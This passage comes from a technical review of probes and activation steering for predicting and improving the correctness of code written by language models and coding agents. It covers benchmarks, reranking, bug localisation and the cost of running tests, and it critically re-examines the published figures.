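The steering experiments cover only DiffuCoder-7B and one benchmark. Pass@1 was 0.433 without steering and averaged 0.429 when steering along ten random directions. Steering towards passing programs lowered it to 0.388, and steering towards failing ones lowered it to 0.298. A follow-up tested other forms of steering on 30 tasks. Without steering, 15 programs passed and 26 compiled.

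| Direction and positions | Pass, added | Compile, added | Pass, subtracted | Compile, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness direction, all positions | 14 | 24 | 5 | 16 |
| Correctness direction, masked positions only | 15 | 25 | 10 | 21 |
| Random directions, all positions | 15 | 22 | 14 | 24 |
| Direction that makes reference solutions more probable, all positions | 5 | 9 | 15 | 27 |

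Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a modest gain, since 11 percentage points would be only about three tasks. The damage from subtracting the correctness direction is clearer: ten fewer programs pass, compared with one fewer when subtracting random directions of the same length. But the number of programs that compile also drops by ten. Subtracting the direction only at masked positions lowers both numbers by five. Much of the damage may therefore be broken syntax, so these results are weak evidence that the direction controls whether a program does the right thing.

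Miglani and colleagues suggest that "correct" may be too general an instruction. One failing program needs a different loop boundary, another needs an update that was left out, and a third needs a new algorithm. A direction averaged over all these failures can separate failing programs from passing ones without encoding any of the repairs. Later layers may also partly undo the change to the hidden state.

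### Sparse autoencoder features

Ribeiro and colleagues propose using a sparse autoencoder to test whether the correctness direction reflects what programs do or combines correlated cues. This network rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier attempt by Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*.

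Tahimic and Cheng used Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model that solved 29.9% of MBPP's tasks. They took the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model had written any code, so their features can reflect the task but not a bug in the program. The feature that best predicted success and the one that best predicted failure each had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Tahimic and Cheng emphasise an F1 of 0.821 for predicting failure, but predicting failure every time would also give 0.82, because about 70% of the programs failed.

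The steering experiment used a feature that was active more often before correct programs than before incorrect ones. Adding it repaired 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At a pass rate of 29.9%, this means a gain of about 2.8 percentage points and a loss of about 4.4, so the model would solve fewer tasks overall.

Tahimic and Cheng propose to steer only when the failure feature predicts an error. But the feature has a recall of 0.985 and a precision of 0.703, which implies that it flags about 98% of all tasks, including nearly all those the model would have solved. Selective steering with this feature and threshold would therefore be almost the same as constant steering.

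They also removed the steering feature's direction from every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state. This broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. They conclude that the feature is necessary for generating code, which fits the outputs, since the model now wrote comments or nothing at all. But a feature the model needs to write code may have little to do with whether that code is correct. Adding the feature mostly raised the probability of spaces, tabs and comment markers, although some of the repaired programs contained real changes to the algorithm.

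### What the conflicting results show

Pushing the hidden state away from the correctness direction made the code worse in all the studies, but pushing towards it helped only in some. The studies used different models and chose the direction in different ways, so the failure in DiffuCoder doesn't refute the gains in Qwen2.5-Coder. The harm is less informative than the gains because it is easier to break working code than to repair broken code.

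Steering is more convincing when every program needs the same kind of change. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) used mean differences in activations to make three code models prefer a particular programming language or library, often even when the prompt asked for another. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025) studied the narrower task of predicting types in five models and found representations that carried over between programming languages.

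Some papers also report positive results for broader targets. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) reports fewer security flaws and better functional correctness from steering individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. In natural language, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports effects of at least 4 percentage points in all six models it covers, with directions fitted on 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested on 617 others. That paper counted an answer as correct if the answer shared more words with the right answers than with the wrong ones. A change of wording alone could therefore make an answer count as correct, whereas it would not make a failing program pass its tests.

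None of the steering results for general code correctness described here uses a direction fitted on one benchmark and applied to another. Such a test would be hard to pass, since *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that steering effects already vary with the dataset, prompt template and layer, and can shrink under modest shifts. The test would need random directions of the same length for comparison, a layer and steering strength chosen without the target benchmark's tasks, and separate counts of programs that fail to compile and programs that run but return wrong results. A probe can fail this test and still be useful for scoring programs.

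## Probes on single lines and on coding agents

The probes described so far give one score to a short, complete program. A programmer repairing a failed program would rather know which line to look at, and a coding agent may change a large repository many times before it finishes. Labels are harder to get in both cases, because a failed test doesn't identify the faulty line and each of an agent's edits needs its own test run.

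### Line labels from repaired programs

Klassert obtained line labels by having the model Nemotron-3-Nano repair LiveCodeBench programs that Qwen3-Coder or GPT-OSS-20B had got wrong. The model was told to change as little as possible and had up to four attempts at each program. Klassert kept the first repair that passed all the tests and compared it with the original token by token. A line counts as faulty if the repair changed any token on it, ignoring spaces and comments. If the repair only inserted code, the original line after the insertion counts as faulty.

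These labels depend on which repair the model made. For example, a loop that adds up a list might start at the second element by mistake. One repair corrects the loop's starting point, and another sets the initial total to the first element, so each marks a different line as faulty. Klassert checked 100 labelled samples by hand, and the labels matched the location of the bug in nearly 90% of them.

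The hardest failures are probably missing from the data, because none of the four repair attempts worked for 1,928 of Qwen3-Coder's 3,963 failed programs, or for 893 of GPT-OSS's 1,504.

### Faulty lines among mixed programs

Klassert first looked for faulty lines in a mixture of passing and failing programs, using decision trees and an LSTM instead of a linear probe. The AUROC for single lines was 0.72 to 0.76, well below the whole-program results on the same benchmark.

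Even these figures may depend heavily on how well the probes recognise failed programs. In Qwen3-Coder's full data set, about 78% of the correct lines belong to programs that pass. A score that identified every failing program but gave all the lines in a program the same value would rank each faulty line above that 78% and tie with the other 22%, for an AUROC of 0.78 + 0.22/2 = 0.89. A score with no information about individual lines could therefore have a higher AUROC than all of the line probes.

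Results are even worse for deciding which lines to flag. About 13.5% of the lines in this data set are faulty, so flagging every line would give an F1 of about 0.24. The trees reached 0.23 when they scored every token and 0.26 when they used only the last code token of each line. The LSTM reached 0.28. Trying nine thresholds raised the best result to 0.32.

### Ranking the lines of a failed program

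The task is easier when the program is already known to be wrong and the probe only has to rank its lines. Klassert trained and tested only on repaired programs, which average 25 lines for Qwen3-Coder and 29 for GPT-OSS. The table gives the share of programs in which the probe ranked a faulty line first or in the top three.

| Ranking | Qwen3-Coder, first | Qwen3-Coder, top three | GPT-OSS, first | GPT-OSS, top three |
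|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token score in the line | 62% | 81% | 49% | 71% |
| Score of the line's last code token | 57% | 74% | 34% | 62% |
| Random order | 38% | 59% | 19% | 38% |

Random ranking does so well for Qwen3-Coder because the repairs changed about 42% of all lines. Klassert's totals imply that the programs fall into two groups. In about 45% of them, the repair changed at most three lines, averaging fewer than 2 out of 20. In the other 55%, it changed an average of about 18 out of 29, so a random guess would usually succeed.

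The probe must also have found many of the small faults. If the test programs have the same mix of heavily and lightly changed programs, a probe that succeeded on every heavily changed program would still need to succeed on more than half of the others to reach 81% overall. Three random guesses would find a faulty line in only about a quarter of the lightly changed programs.

Part of this success may come from favouring long lines. The best method gives each line the highest score of any of its tokens, so a long line has more chances of a high score. A long line also has more tokens that a repair might change, so it is more likely to count as faulty. Ranking lines by length would have been a more demanding baseline than random order. The GPT-OSS results are also less certain because the published rates correspond to only 79 test programs, so the 71% has a standard error of about 5 points.

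### Locating bugs without line labels

A probe trained only on whole-program labels can learn to locate bugs. In *Where's the Bug?*, Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025) trained a small attention layer on a language model's hidden states to classify code as buggy or clean. The layer gives each token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the classification. They then ranked the lines by total weight, on the assumption that the most informative tokens tend to be where the bug is.

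They tested this on eight datasets in Python, Java and C, with bugs that ranged from students' syntax errors to faults in real Java projects. The top-ranked line was faulty in 35% of cases on average, nearly twice the rate they got by prompting GPT-4o. The code averaged between 9 and 63 lines, depending on the dataset. At these lengths, a random guess would find a single faulty line roughly 5% of the time. People wrote most of this code, so the language model was mostly reading programs it had not written itself.

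Klassert's line probes have not been tested on another benchmark, since the line labels cover only LiveCodeBench. Klassert reports that the risk assessment framework of Yuheng Huang and colleagues detected errors in Java after training only on Python, which is some evidence of transfer between languages. The framework's best top-three rate was 64%, on a benchmark of code edits.

### Labelling an agent's program after every edit

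A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands, and using the output to decide what to do next. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, asked whether the model's hidden states reflect the current condition of the program. They ran the models Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro, all of which require changes to real software repositories.

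Each model attempted each task up to ten times, with a limit of 100 steps per attempt. The resulting 22,714 runs had a median of 52 steps but only two edits. Silva and colleagues saved the program after every edit and checked four properties: whether it parses or compiles, whether it passes all the benchmark's tests, whether fewer tests fail than at the start, and whether any test that used to pass now fails.

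Every token the model generates gets the labels of the latest edit. Suppose the second edit, at step 30, makes all the tests pass, and the third comes at step 45. Every token from step 30 until the third edit then has the label "fully correct". Tokens before the first edit get the labels of the original program.

The researchers recorded a hidden state at every fifth token and fitted a logistic regression for each property at five layers. They kept all runs of a task in the same part of the data split. For full correctness, the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen3.6 and 0.73 for Laguna on both benchmarks. The 22.4 million hidden states come from only 1,231 tasks.

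### From one agent benchmark to the other

Unlike the line study, the agent study tests the probes under benchmark shift. The table shows AUROC for full correctness at the best of the five layers.

| Model | Verified, fitted on itself | Verified, from Pro | Pro, fitted on itself | Pro, from Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.828 | 0.781 | 0.832 | 0.767 |
| Laguna | 0.727 | 0.669 | 0.732 | 0.645 |

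The transferred probes keep between 63% and 86% of the advantage over chance. Choosing the layer is much less of a problem than it was for directions fitted on a few dozen pairs. The best layer on the source benchmark is also the best on the target in three of the four transfers, and in the fourth it scores only 0.003 below the best layer. But the shift between these benchmarks is mild compared with moving from contest problems to library tasks, since both use real repositories and the same agent software.

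The probe for whether a program parses or compiles did not transfer between benchmarks. Laguna's probe reached 0.779 on SWE-bench Pro, but for both models, probes fitted on one benchmark scored at most 0.564 on the other. Silva and colleagues note that nearly all programs in SWE-bench Verified parse, whereas SWE-bench Pro includes more programming languages and many more failures.

The Pro probe may also have learned to recognise the programming language. Its AUROC was already 0.760 in the first layer, where context has been mixed into the hidden state only once. If programs in some languages fail to compile more often, a probe can predict many of the failures from the language alone.

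### Progress and difficulty as shortcuts

The full-correctness probe could just be detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. The original program fails at least one test, because the task is to make it pass them all. Suppose each run has a single edit halfway through, and half of these edits are correct. Then half of all hidden states come before the edit and are labeled "incorrect", a quarter follow a correct edit, and a quarter follow an incorrect one.

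A score that only detects whether an edit has happened would rank the states after a correct edit above two thirds of the incorrect states and tie with the remaining third. Its AUROC would be 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.83, even though it can't distinguish a correct edit from an incorrect one. It matches Qwen3.6's result by coincidence, since real runs have different numbers of edits at different times. Still, the example shows that an AUROC of this size needs to be compared with step number and with the number of edits so far, and Silva and colleagues report neither comparison.

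Their only control was to refit the probes on randomly shuffled labels, which lowered AUROC to about 0.50. Shuffling removes the labels' connection to everything else, including step number and task difficulty, so a probe that relied entirely on either of these would also have fallen to 0.50.

Task difficulty alone can predict agents' success on SWE-bench Verified fairly well. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, cite a predictor by Ge and colleagues that uses only features of the task. It predicted success on held-out tasks with an AUROC of 0.841, or 0.786 when it had only the problem statement. These figures are similar to those of Silva and colleagues, though they predict the current state of the program rather than the final result.

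Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then reused Silva and colleagues' SWE-bench Verified runs, along with three other collections, to compare successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. Laguna had both successful and failed runs on 203 of the 500 tasks, and Qwen3.6 on 174. A pooled AUROC pairs successful runs with failed runs across all tasks, and only about 0.07% of the Laguna pairs come from the same task. A score based only on how often the agent fails each task reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945 across the collections.

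Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early in a run, hidden-state probes and predictors based on the agent's visible actions were little or no better than chance at predicting which attempts at a given task would fail (within-task AUROC 0.50 to 0.55). Prediction improved later in the run and was better for weaker agents. When they replayed the runs with a fixed token budget, stopping unpromising runs early helped only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

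These results are compatible with the finding of Silva and colleagues, because a hidden state could represent the current program well and still contain little information about how the run will end. But they mean that the 0.83 can't be taken as a measure of how well the probe tells a good attempt from a bad one. The hidden-state comparison within tasks also covers only SWE-bench Verified, so whether such a signal would carry over to another benchmark is untested.

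### Predicting 25 steps ahead

Silva and colleagues also fitted probes to predict the program's condition k steps later, for k up to 50. For Laguna's full-correctness probe, the best layer gave roughly these AUROC values:

| Benchmark | Current program | 25 steps ahead | 50 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

They conclude that the agent represents programs it has not yet written, and they call how far ahead it does so its "latent programming horizon". The limit of about 25 steps is where the curves flatten out, though on SWE-bench Pro the AUROC is still clearly above 0.5 at 50 steps.

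A probe can sometimes make a correct prediction 25 steps ahead just by classifying the current program. If the agent makes its last edit at step 30, for example, the program at step 35 is the same as at step 60, and so is its label. With an average of 3.5 edits per run, this must happen often. It becomes less common as k grows, so AUROC would fall even if the hidden states contained no information about future programs.

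Task difficulty could explain the flat part of the curve, because it stays the same throughout a run and helps the probe equally at any distance. Together, the two explanations would produce a steep fall followed by a plateau above chance, as in the measured curves.

A stricter test would use only states where the current program fails and the agent edits it again within the next k steps. It would compare states followed by a passing program with states followed by a failing one, matched by task and step number. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 would be evidence that the hidden state contains information about the coming edit. Silva and colleagues have published their runs, with up to ten attempts per task, so other researchers could try this on the tasks where the attempts had different results.

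## Probe scores as a substitute for running tests

A probe score can support several decisions, and a score that works for one of them may fail at another:

| Decision | What the score has to predict | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Which of a task's candidates to keep | Which program passes | Selection accuracy or within-problem AUROC |
| Which problems need testing | Whether the model usually solves the problem | AUROC over problems |
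| When to call a stronger judge | Whether the model's own verdict is right | AUROC for verdict correctness |

Campos and colleagues think their predictors suit the second decision better than the first, because within-problem AUROC was low when the programming language changed.

### Reranking a model's own programs

Ribeiro and Devanbu tested the first decision in an experiment closer to practice than their test with one correct program among four. For each of 121 HumanEval tasks and 367 BigCodeBench tasks, they had each of their four models write ten programs, then ranked the ten using a LAT direction for the same model. They measured pass@rank-k, the share of tasks with at least one correct program among the k highest-scoring ones, and compared it with pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt.

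On HumanEval, the best set of directions improved on pass@1 by 21.3% on average, compared with 17.7% for RankEF, a ranker trained on test results. On BigCodeBench, the average gain was 51.1%, compared with 32.5% for random selection, the strongest baseline there. These gains are relative, so a model that solves 60% of tasks in one attempt would reach 72.8% with a 21.3% gain and 70.6% with a 17.7% gain. A model that solves 8% would reach 12.1% with a 51.1% gain and 10.6% with a 32.5% gain.

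The gains also can't refer to the top-ranked program alone. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems for which that program was correct, next to pass@1.

| Model | pass@1 | Random choice | Token likelihood | LAT from HumanEval | LAT from MBPP+ | LAT from synthetic | RankEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34.7 | 38.0 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen | 85.1 | 64.5 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 28.1 | 85.1 | 81.0 |
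| CodeLlama | 41.3 | 35.5 | 39.7 | 35.5 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| OpenCoder | 78.5 | 76.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 80.2 | 75.2 |

Only Mistral clearly gains from keeping the top-ranked program, so most of the reported improvement must come from counting a task as solved when any of the top two to five programs is correct. With Mistral's HumanEval direction, for example, the top five included a correct program for 64.5% of tasks, close to the 67.8% for which any of the ten programs was correct. But someone still has to find the correct program among those five, and a single attempt is the wrong comparison because five programs chosen at random would also beat it.

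Ranking is harder when the candidates are sampled at a higher temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Ribeiro and Devanbu measured pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 but sampled the ten candidates at 1.0 to make them more varied. For Qwen, a random candidate was correct in 64.5% of tasks, compared with 85.1% for a single attempt at the lower temperature. Ranking the candidates by Qwen's best directions raised the result to 85.1%, so a user who wanted one program would have gained nothing from generating ten and ranking them.

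Directions fitted on MBPP+ did worse than random choice for all four models. Qwen's direction selected a correct program in only 28.1% of tasks, so it must have ranked many failing programs above passing ones. The synthetic directions did best on average, at 59.5%, but this is no better than the average pass@1 of 59.9%.

On BigCodeBench, the experiment used only tasks that three stronger models had failed, so correct programs were rare. Averaged over the four models, the top-ranked program was correct in 5.5% of tasks with synthetic directions, 5.2% with MBPP+ directions, 5.4% with RankEF and 4.6% with random choice. Synthetic directions thus picked about 13 more correct programs than random choice in 1,468 choices. Directions fitted on BigCodeBench did worst, at 3.5%. For Qwen and OpenCoder, even the best direction (7.1% and 8.4%) stayed below the model's pass@1 (7.4% and 11.4%).

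This order reverses the one in the four-candidate test, where the BigCodeBench directions did best and the synthetic ones worst. Ribeiro and Devanbu suggest that a model's correctness signal may be more consistent for programs it wrote. They also report that only a few differences between methods were statistically significant.

### A ranker trained on test results

Unlike a probe, RankEF is a separate language model that takes the task and the program as text input. In *Sifting through the Chaff*, Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024) built it from CodeT5+, a code model with 770 million parameters. They trained it both to classify a program as correct, returning a wrong result, or failing to run, and to write out the error, including the line number and message or the expected and actual output. The programs must be run to train RankEF, but it can then rank new programs without running them.

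Sun and colleagues trained their ranker on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, and also tested it on other benchmarks. Choosing CodeLlama's top-ranked program instead of a random one raised the share of correct choices by 54% on APPS, 26% on HumanEval and 9% on MBPP. The gains on HumanEval and MBPP were smaller partly because those benchmarks are easier, so a random program is already correct more often. Still, a ranker trained on many thousands of programs can also lose much of its benefit on another benchmark.

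To reproduce RankEF, Ribeiro and Devanbu used 72 GPU hours to generate programs, 10 CPU hours to run them and 90 GPU hours for training. Fitting a LAT direction takes seconds. LAT takes longer to score each task (0.40 seconds, compared with 0.20 for RankEF), but RankEF would have to rank about three million tasks before its faster scoring made up for its longer set-up.

The accuracy comparison may be slightly unfair to RankEF. Ribeiro and Devanbu trained one ranker on programs by CodeT5+ and used it for all four models, whereas Sun and colleagues recommend a separate ranker for each model because models make different errors. But Sun and colleagues also found that rankers trained on another model's programs help, with one raising GPT-3.5's result on hard APPS problems from 4.3% to 10.1%.

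### Agreement between samples

When a model writes several programs for one problem, their agreement may indicate whether it can solve the problem. Measuring agreement needs no correctness labels. EigenScore, which Campos and colleagues tested, does this with hidden states. It takes the last layer's state at the end of each of m programs and computes

E = (1/m) log det(Σ + εI)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of these states and ε is a small constant that keeps the determinant above zero. The more the states spread out, the higher E is, so a low value should indicate a problem that the model solves. All programs for a problem share one value, so EigenScore can't choose among them.

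The table gives AUROC for predicting whether at least half of a problem's programs pass. Confidence is averaged over the same programs.

| Model | Method | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | Three languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | EigenScore | 0.504 | 0.658 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Confidence | 0.877 | 0.671 | 0.774 |
| gpt-oss | EigenScore | 0.660 | 0.518 | 0.586 |
| gpt-oss | Confidence | 0.698 | 0.678 | 0.623 |

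EigenScore has no fitted weights to carry over, but this helps little when its performance is near chance to begin with. It may perform poorly because it measures distance between hidden states rather than differences in behavior. Two correct programs can use different algorithms, and a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, compare the programs' behavior instead, though still without running them. A model writes one main answer and ten further samples. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judges whether pairs of programs would return the same outputs for all valid inputs, and equivalent programs go into one cluster. If P(C) is the share of programs in cluster C, functional entropy is

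FE = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

and the confidence score is 1 − FE / log(m + 1), where m is the number of further samples. If all 11 programs are equivalent, the score is 1, and if all behave differently, it is 0. Clusters of eight, two and one give an entropy of 0.76 and a score of about 0.68.

The next table gives the average AUROC over five commercial models from Google and OpenAI. Output confidence is the probability the model assigns to "True". The last column uses the program's least certain token, where the model spreads its probability most evenly over the most likely tokens.

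| Benchmark | Functional entropy | Output confidence | Least certain token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (Python) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| MultiPL-E (Java) | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| LiveSQLBench (SQL) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Functional entropy beats output confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. These figures are based on one main answer per problem, so they apply only to the second decision in the opening table. To choose among candidates, a user could score each program with a related measure, the share of samples equivalent to it, which favors programs in the largest cluster.

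Users can apply functional entropy without access to a model's weights, but they need additional samples and a judge to compare them. Bouchard and colleagues found that the AUROC with five samples was within 0.01 to 0.02 of the AUROC with ten in most settings. Five samples require at most 15 comparisons per problem. The judge rarely groups programs that behave differently, but it often separates equivalent SQL queries. Bouchard and colleagues still prefer executing the code when good tests and a reliable environment are available.

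No one has compared functional entropy with a hidden-state probe on the same programs. Bouchard and colleagues suggest training a probe to predict functional entropy, which would avoid the need for extra samples. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* tested a similar idea with three small code models on HumanEval and BigCodeBench. Probes trained to predict agreement in meaning correlated only weakly with correctness, while output confidence from several samples correlated best.

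### When to call a stronger judge

A model can judge its own program in one pass, but its verdict is often wrong. Probe scores for whether the verdict is correct could be used to select only the doubtful verdicts for review by a stronger model or a test run. Suppose 300 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong and only 300 can be checked. Checking 300 at random would catch about 90 of the wrong ones. Qwen3-Coder's value probe reached an AUROC of 0.73 in unseen programming languages. At that AUROC, checking the 300 lowest-scoring verdicts would catch about 156, if the scores for right and wrong verdicts follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.5 would be no better than checking at random, and the ordinary probes were roughly at that level when transferred between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench.

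Researchers in other fields already combine probes with language models that need more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes misuse monitors in which a probe makes the first decision and a language model handles the rest. It cites a system that kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses the same arrangement for high-stakes conversations. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains linear probes on six judge models to predict whether each judge's verdict is right, after the judge has described its uncertainty in words. None of this work tests transfer between code benchmarks.

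The stronger judge also has to improve accuracy enough to justify the tokens it uses. When Campos and colleagues let gpt-oss reason for about 1,100 tokens before each verdict, its balanced accuracy rose only from 62.4% to 67.8%. Judging 1,000 programs this way would take about 1.1 million tokens and still produce many wrong verdicts. Judging only 300 doubtful cases would take about 330,000 tokens.

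### A budget of 1,000 candidates

How many test runs a probe could save depends on where the user sets the threshold. Suppose a model has written 1,000 programs, of which 400 are correct. A threshold keeps 90% of the correct programs and rejects 40% of the incorrect ones:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for testing | 360 | 360 | 720 |
| Rejected without testing | 40 | 240 | 280 |

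The user saves 280 test runs and loses 40 correct programs, or one for every seven runs saved. Skipping 280 programs at random would lose 112 correct programs on average. If the scores of correct and incorrect programs follow normal distributions with the same spread, achieving this result requires a probe with an AUROC of about 0.77.

A weaker probe is much less useful. Many probes transferred between contest problems and library tasks scored around 0.60. Under the same assumption, a threshold that keeps 90% of the correct programs would then reject only 18% of the incorrect ones. The user would skip 147 runs and lose 40 correct programs, while skipping the same number at random would lose 59.

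The result also depends on the pass rate. If 800 of the 1,000 programs were correct, the original threshold would save 160 runs and lose 80 correct programs. Whether that loss matters depends on the task, since a user with nine other passing programs for the same problem can spare one. These numbers are hypothetical because nobody has measured such savings for the probes described here. Campos and colleagues list this measurement as future work.

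Rejection also doesn't prove that a program is wrong. Klassert proposes using a probe first to screen whole programs and then to rank the lines of the suspicious ones. In this example, 40 of the 280 suspicious programs have no bug, but Klassert tested the line ranking only on programs that had failed.

### What happens when the threshold moves

The table shows how the old threshold would classify the same 1,000 programs if a new benchmark shifted every score by a fraction of the within-class standard deviation. AUROC stays at 0.77 for every shift.

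| Change in all scores | Test runs | Correct programs lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 40 |
| Up by 0.5 standard deviations | 850 | 15 |
| Down by 0.5 standard deviations | 555 | 87 |
| Down by 1 standard deviation | 381 | 156 |

A user who only counted test runs would see the last row as a success. A safer rule is to fix the number of programs to test instead of the score threshold, and test the 720 with the highest scores. A uniform shift in scores then doesn't change which programs are tested. This rule needs a batch of programs to rank, so a user can't apply it to a single program as soon as the model has written it.

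A probe's probabilities can also become misleading when the pass rate changes. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the programs with a score of 0.8 pass. Campos and colleagues fitted their probe on equal numbers of passing and failing programs, so its output assumes a pass rate of 50%. The odds p / (1 − p) can be corrected for a new pass rate π by

new odds = old odds × π / (1 − π)

On LiveCodeBench, about 80% of gpt-oss's programs pass, so π / (1 − π) is 4. The correction multiplies a score's odds by 4, so a score of 0.5, which has odds of 1, becomes a probability of 0.8. This works only if the scores of correct programs keep the same distribution as before, and the scores of incorrect programs do too. The correction can't fix a direction that ranks programs badly.

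Measuring the new pass rate requires running tests. Testing one program for each of 100 randomly chosen problems gives an estimate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Functional entropy needs no such correction in some settings. Bouchard and colleagues found that it and its variants were the best-calibrated methods for Python and SQL without any adjustment.

### What a probe costs

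Fitting a probe takes little computing time, but labelling the training programs requires running tests. If the probe later saves 28% of test runs, as in the example, it must score about 3,700 further candidates to make up for the 1,024 labels that Campos and colleagues used for each probe, and about 36,000 to make up for 10,000 labels, roughly the number Klassert used per benchmark. Directions fitted on a few dozen pairs need far fewer labels, but choosing the layer, prompt and read-out position may require more labels from the target benchmark.

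Running tests can also take less computing time than it seems. Ribeiro and Devanbu used 10 hours of processor time to get test results for RankEF on up to 500,000 short programs. That is about 0.07 seconds per program, or somewhat more if they removed duplicates first. When tests for short functions already exist, a probe saves little. It is more useful when each run needs a large software environment, or when a person would have to write the tests.

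The last case is also the hardest to check because, without tests, a user can't label programs for the new tasks. The user has to rely on a probe trained on another benchmark and can't measure its accuracy on the new tasks.

Using a probe also requires access to the model's weights. Ribeiro and Devanbu point out that a direction from one model doesn't work on another's hidden states, though the model can score programs from any source. A user who switches models must therefore fit and check a new probe. Output confidence needs only token probabilities, which some commercial services provide.

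### A procedure for a new benchmark or language

The studies suggest the following procedure for a user who can run at least some tests on the new tasks:

1. Choose the decision that the score should support, and use the matching measure throughout.
2. Draw about 200 problems at random, have the model write several programs for each, and run the tests. Divide the problems into two halves and keep all programs for a problem in the same half.
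3. On the first half, measure output confidence and token likelihood. To choose among candidates, also measure random choice and a single attempt at low temperature.
4. Apply the existing probe to the first half, and use this half to choose its layer, prompt and read-out position. If it does no better than confidence, fit a new probe on some of these problems and check it on the others.
5. Set the testing budget or threshold on the first half.
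6. Compare the chosen probe with confidence once on the second half, and count the test runs saved and the correct programs lost. Estimate the margin of error by resampling whole problems.
7. Keep the probe only if its lead is larger than this margin and justifies the cost of labelling.

A probe should outperform output confidence, because output confidence needs no labels and performed almost as well after Campos and colleagues changed the benchmark or language. But it can be a weak baseline. In the reranking experiment on HumanEval, picking programs by the probability of "True" gave a correct program less often than picking at random for all four models, while picking by token likelihood did better on average. For small models, beating output confidence alone is therefore weak evidence that a probe is useful.

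The second half of the sample can detect only large differences. If the model solves half of 100 problems, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05. Comparing two methods on the same problems reduces the uncertainty but could still easily miss a lead of 0.03.

Once the probe is in use, the rejection rate gives early warning of a shift in scores without needing labels. In the example, it rises from 28% to about 45% when all scores fall by half a standard deviation. A lower pass rate could also raise it, so the user has to test a random sample of rejected programs to find the cause. About 14% of them should pass under the original conditions and about 20% after the shift. Telling these two rates apart takes several hundred test runs, which reduces the savings further.
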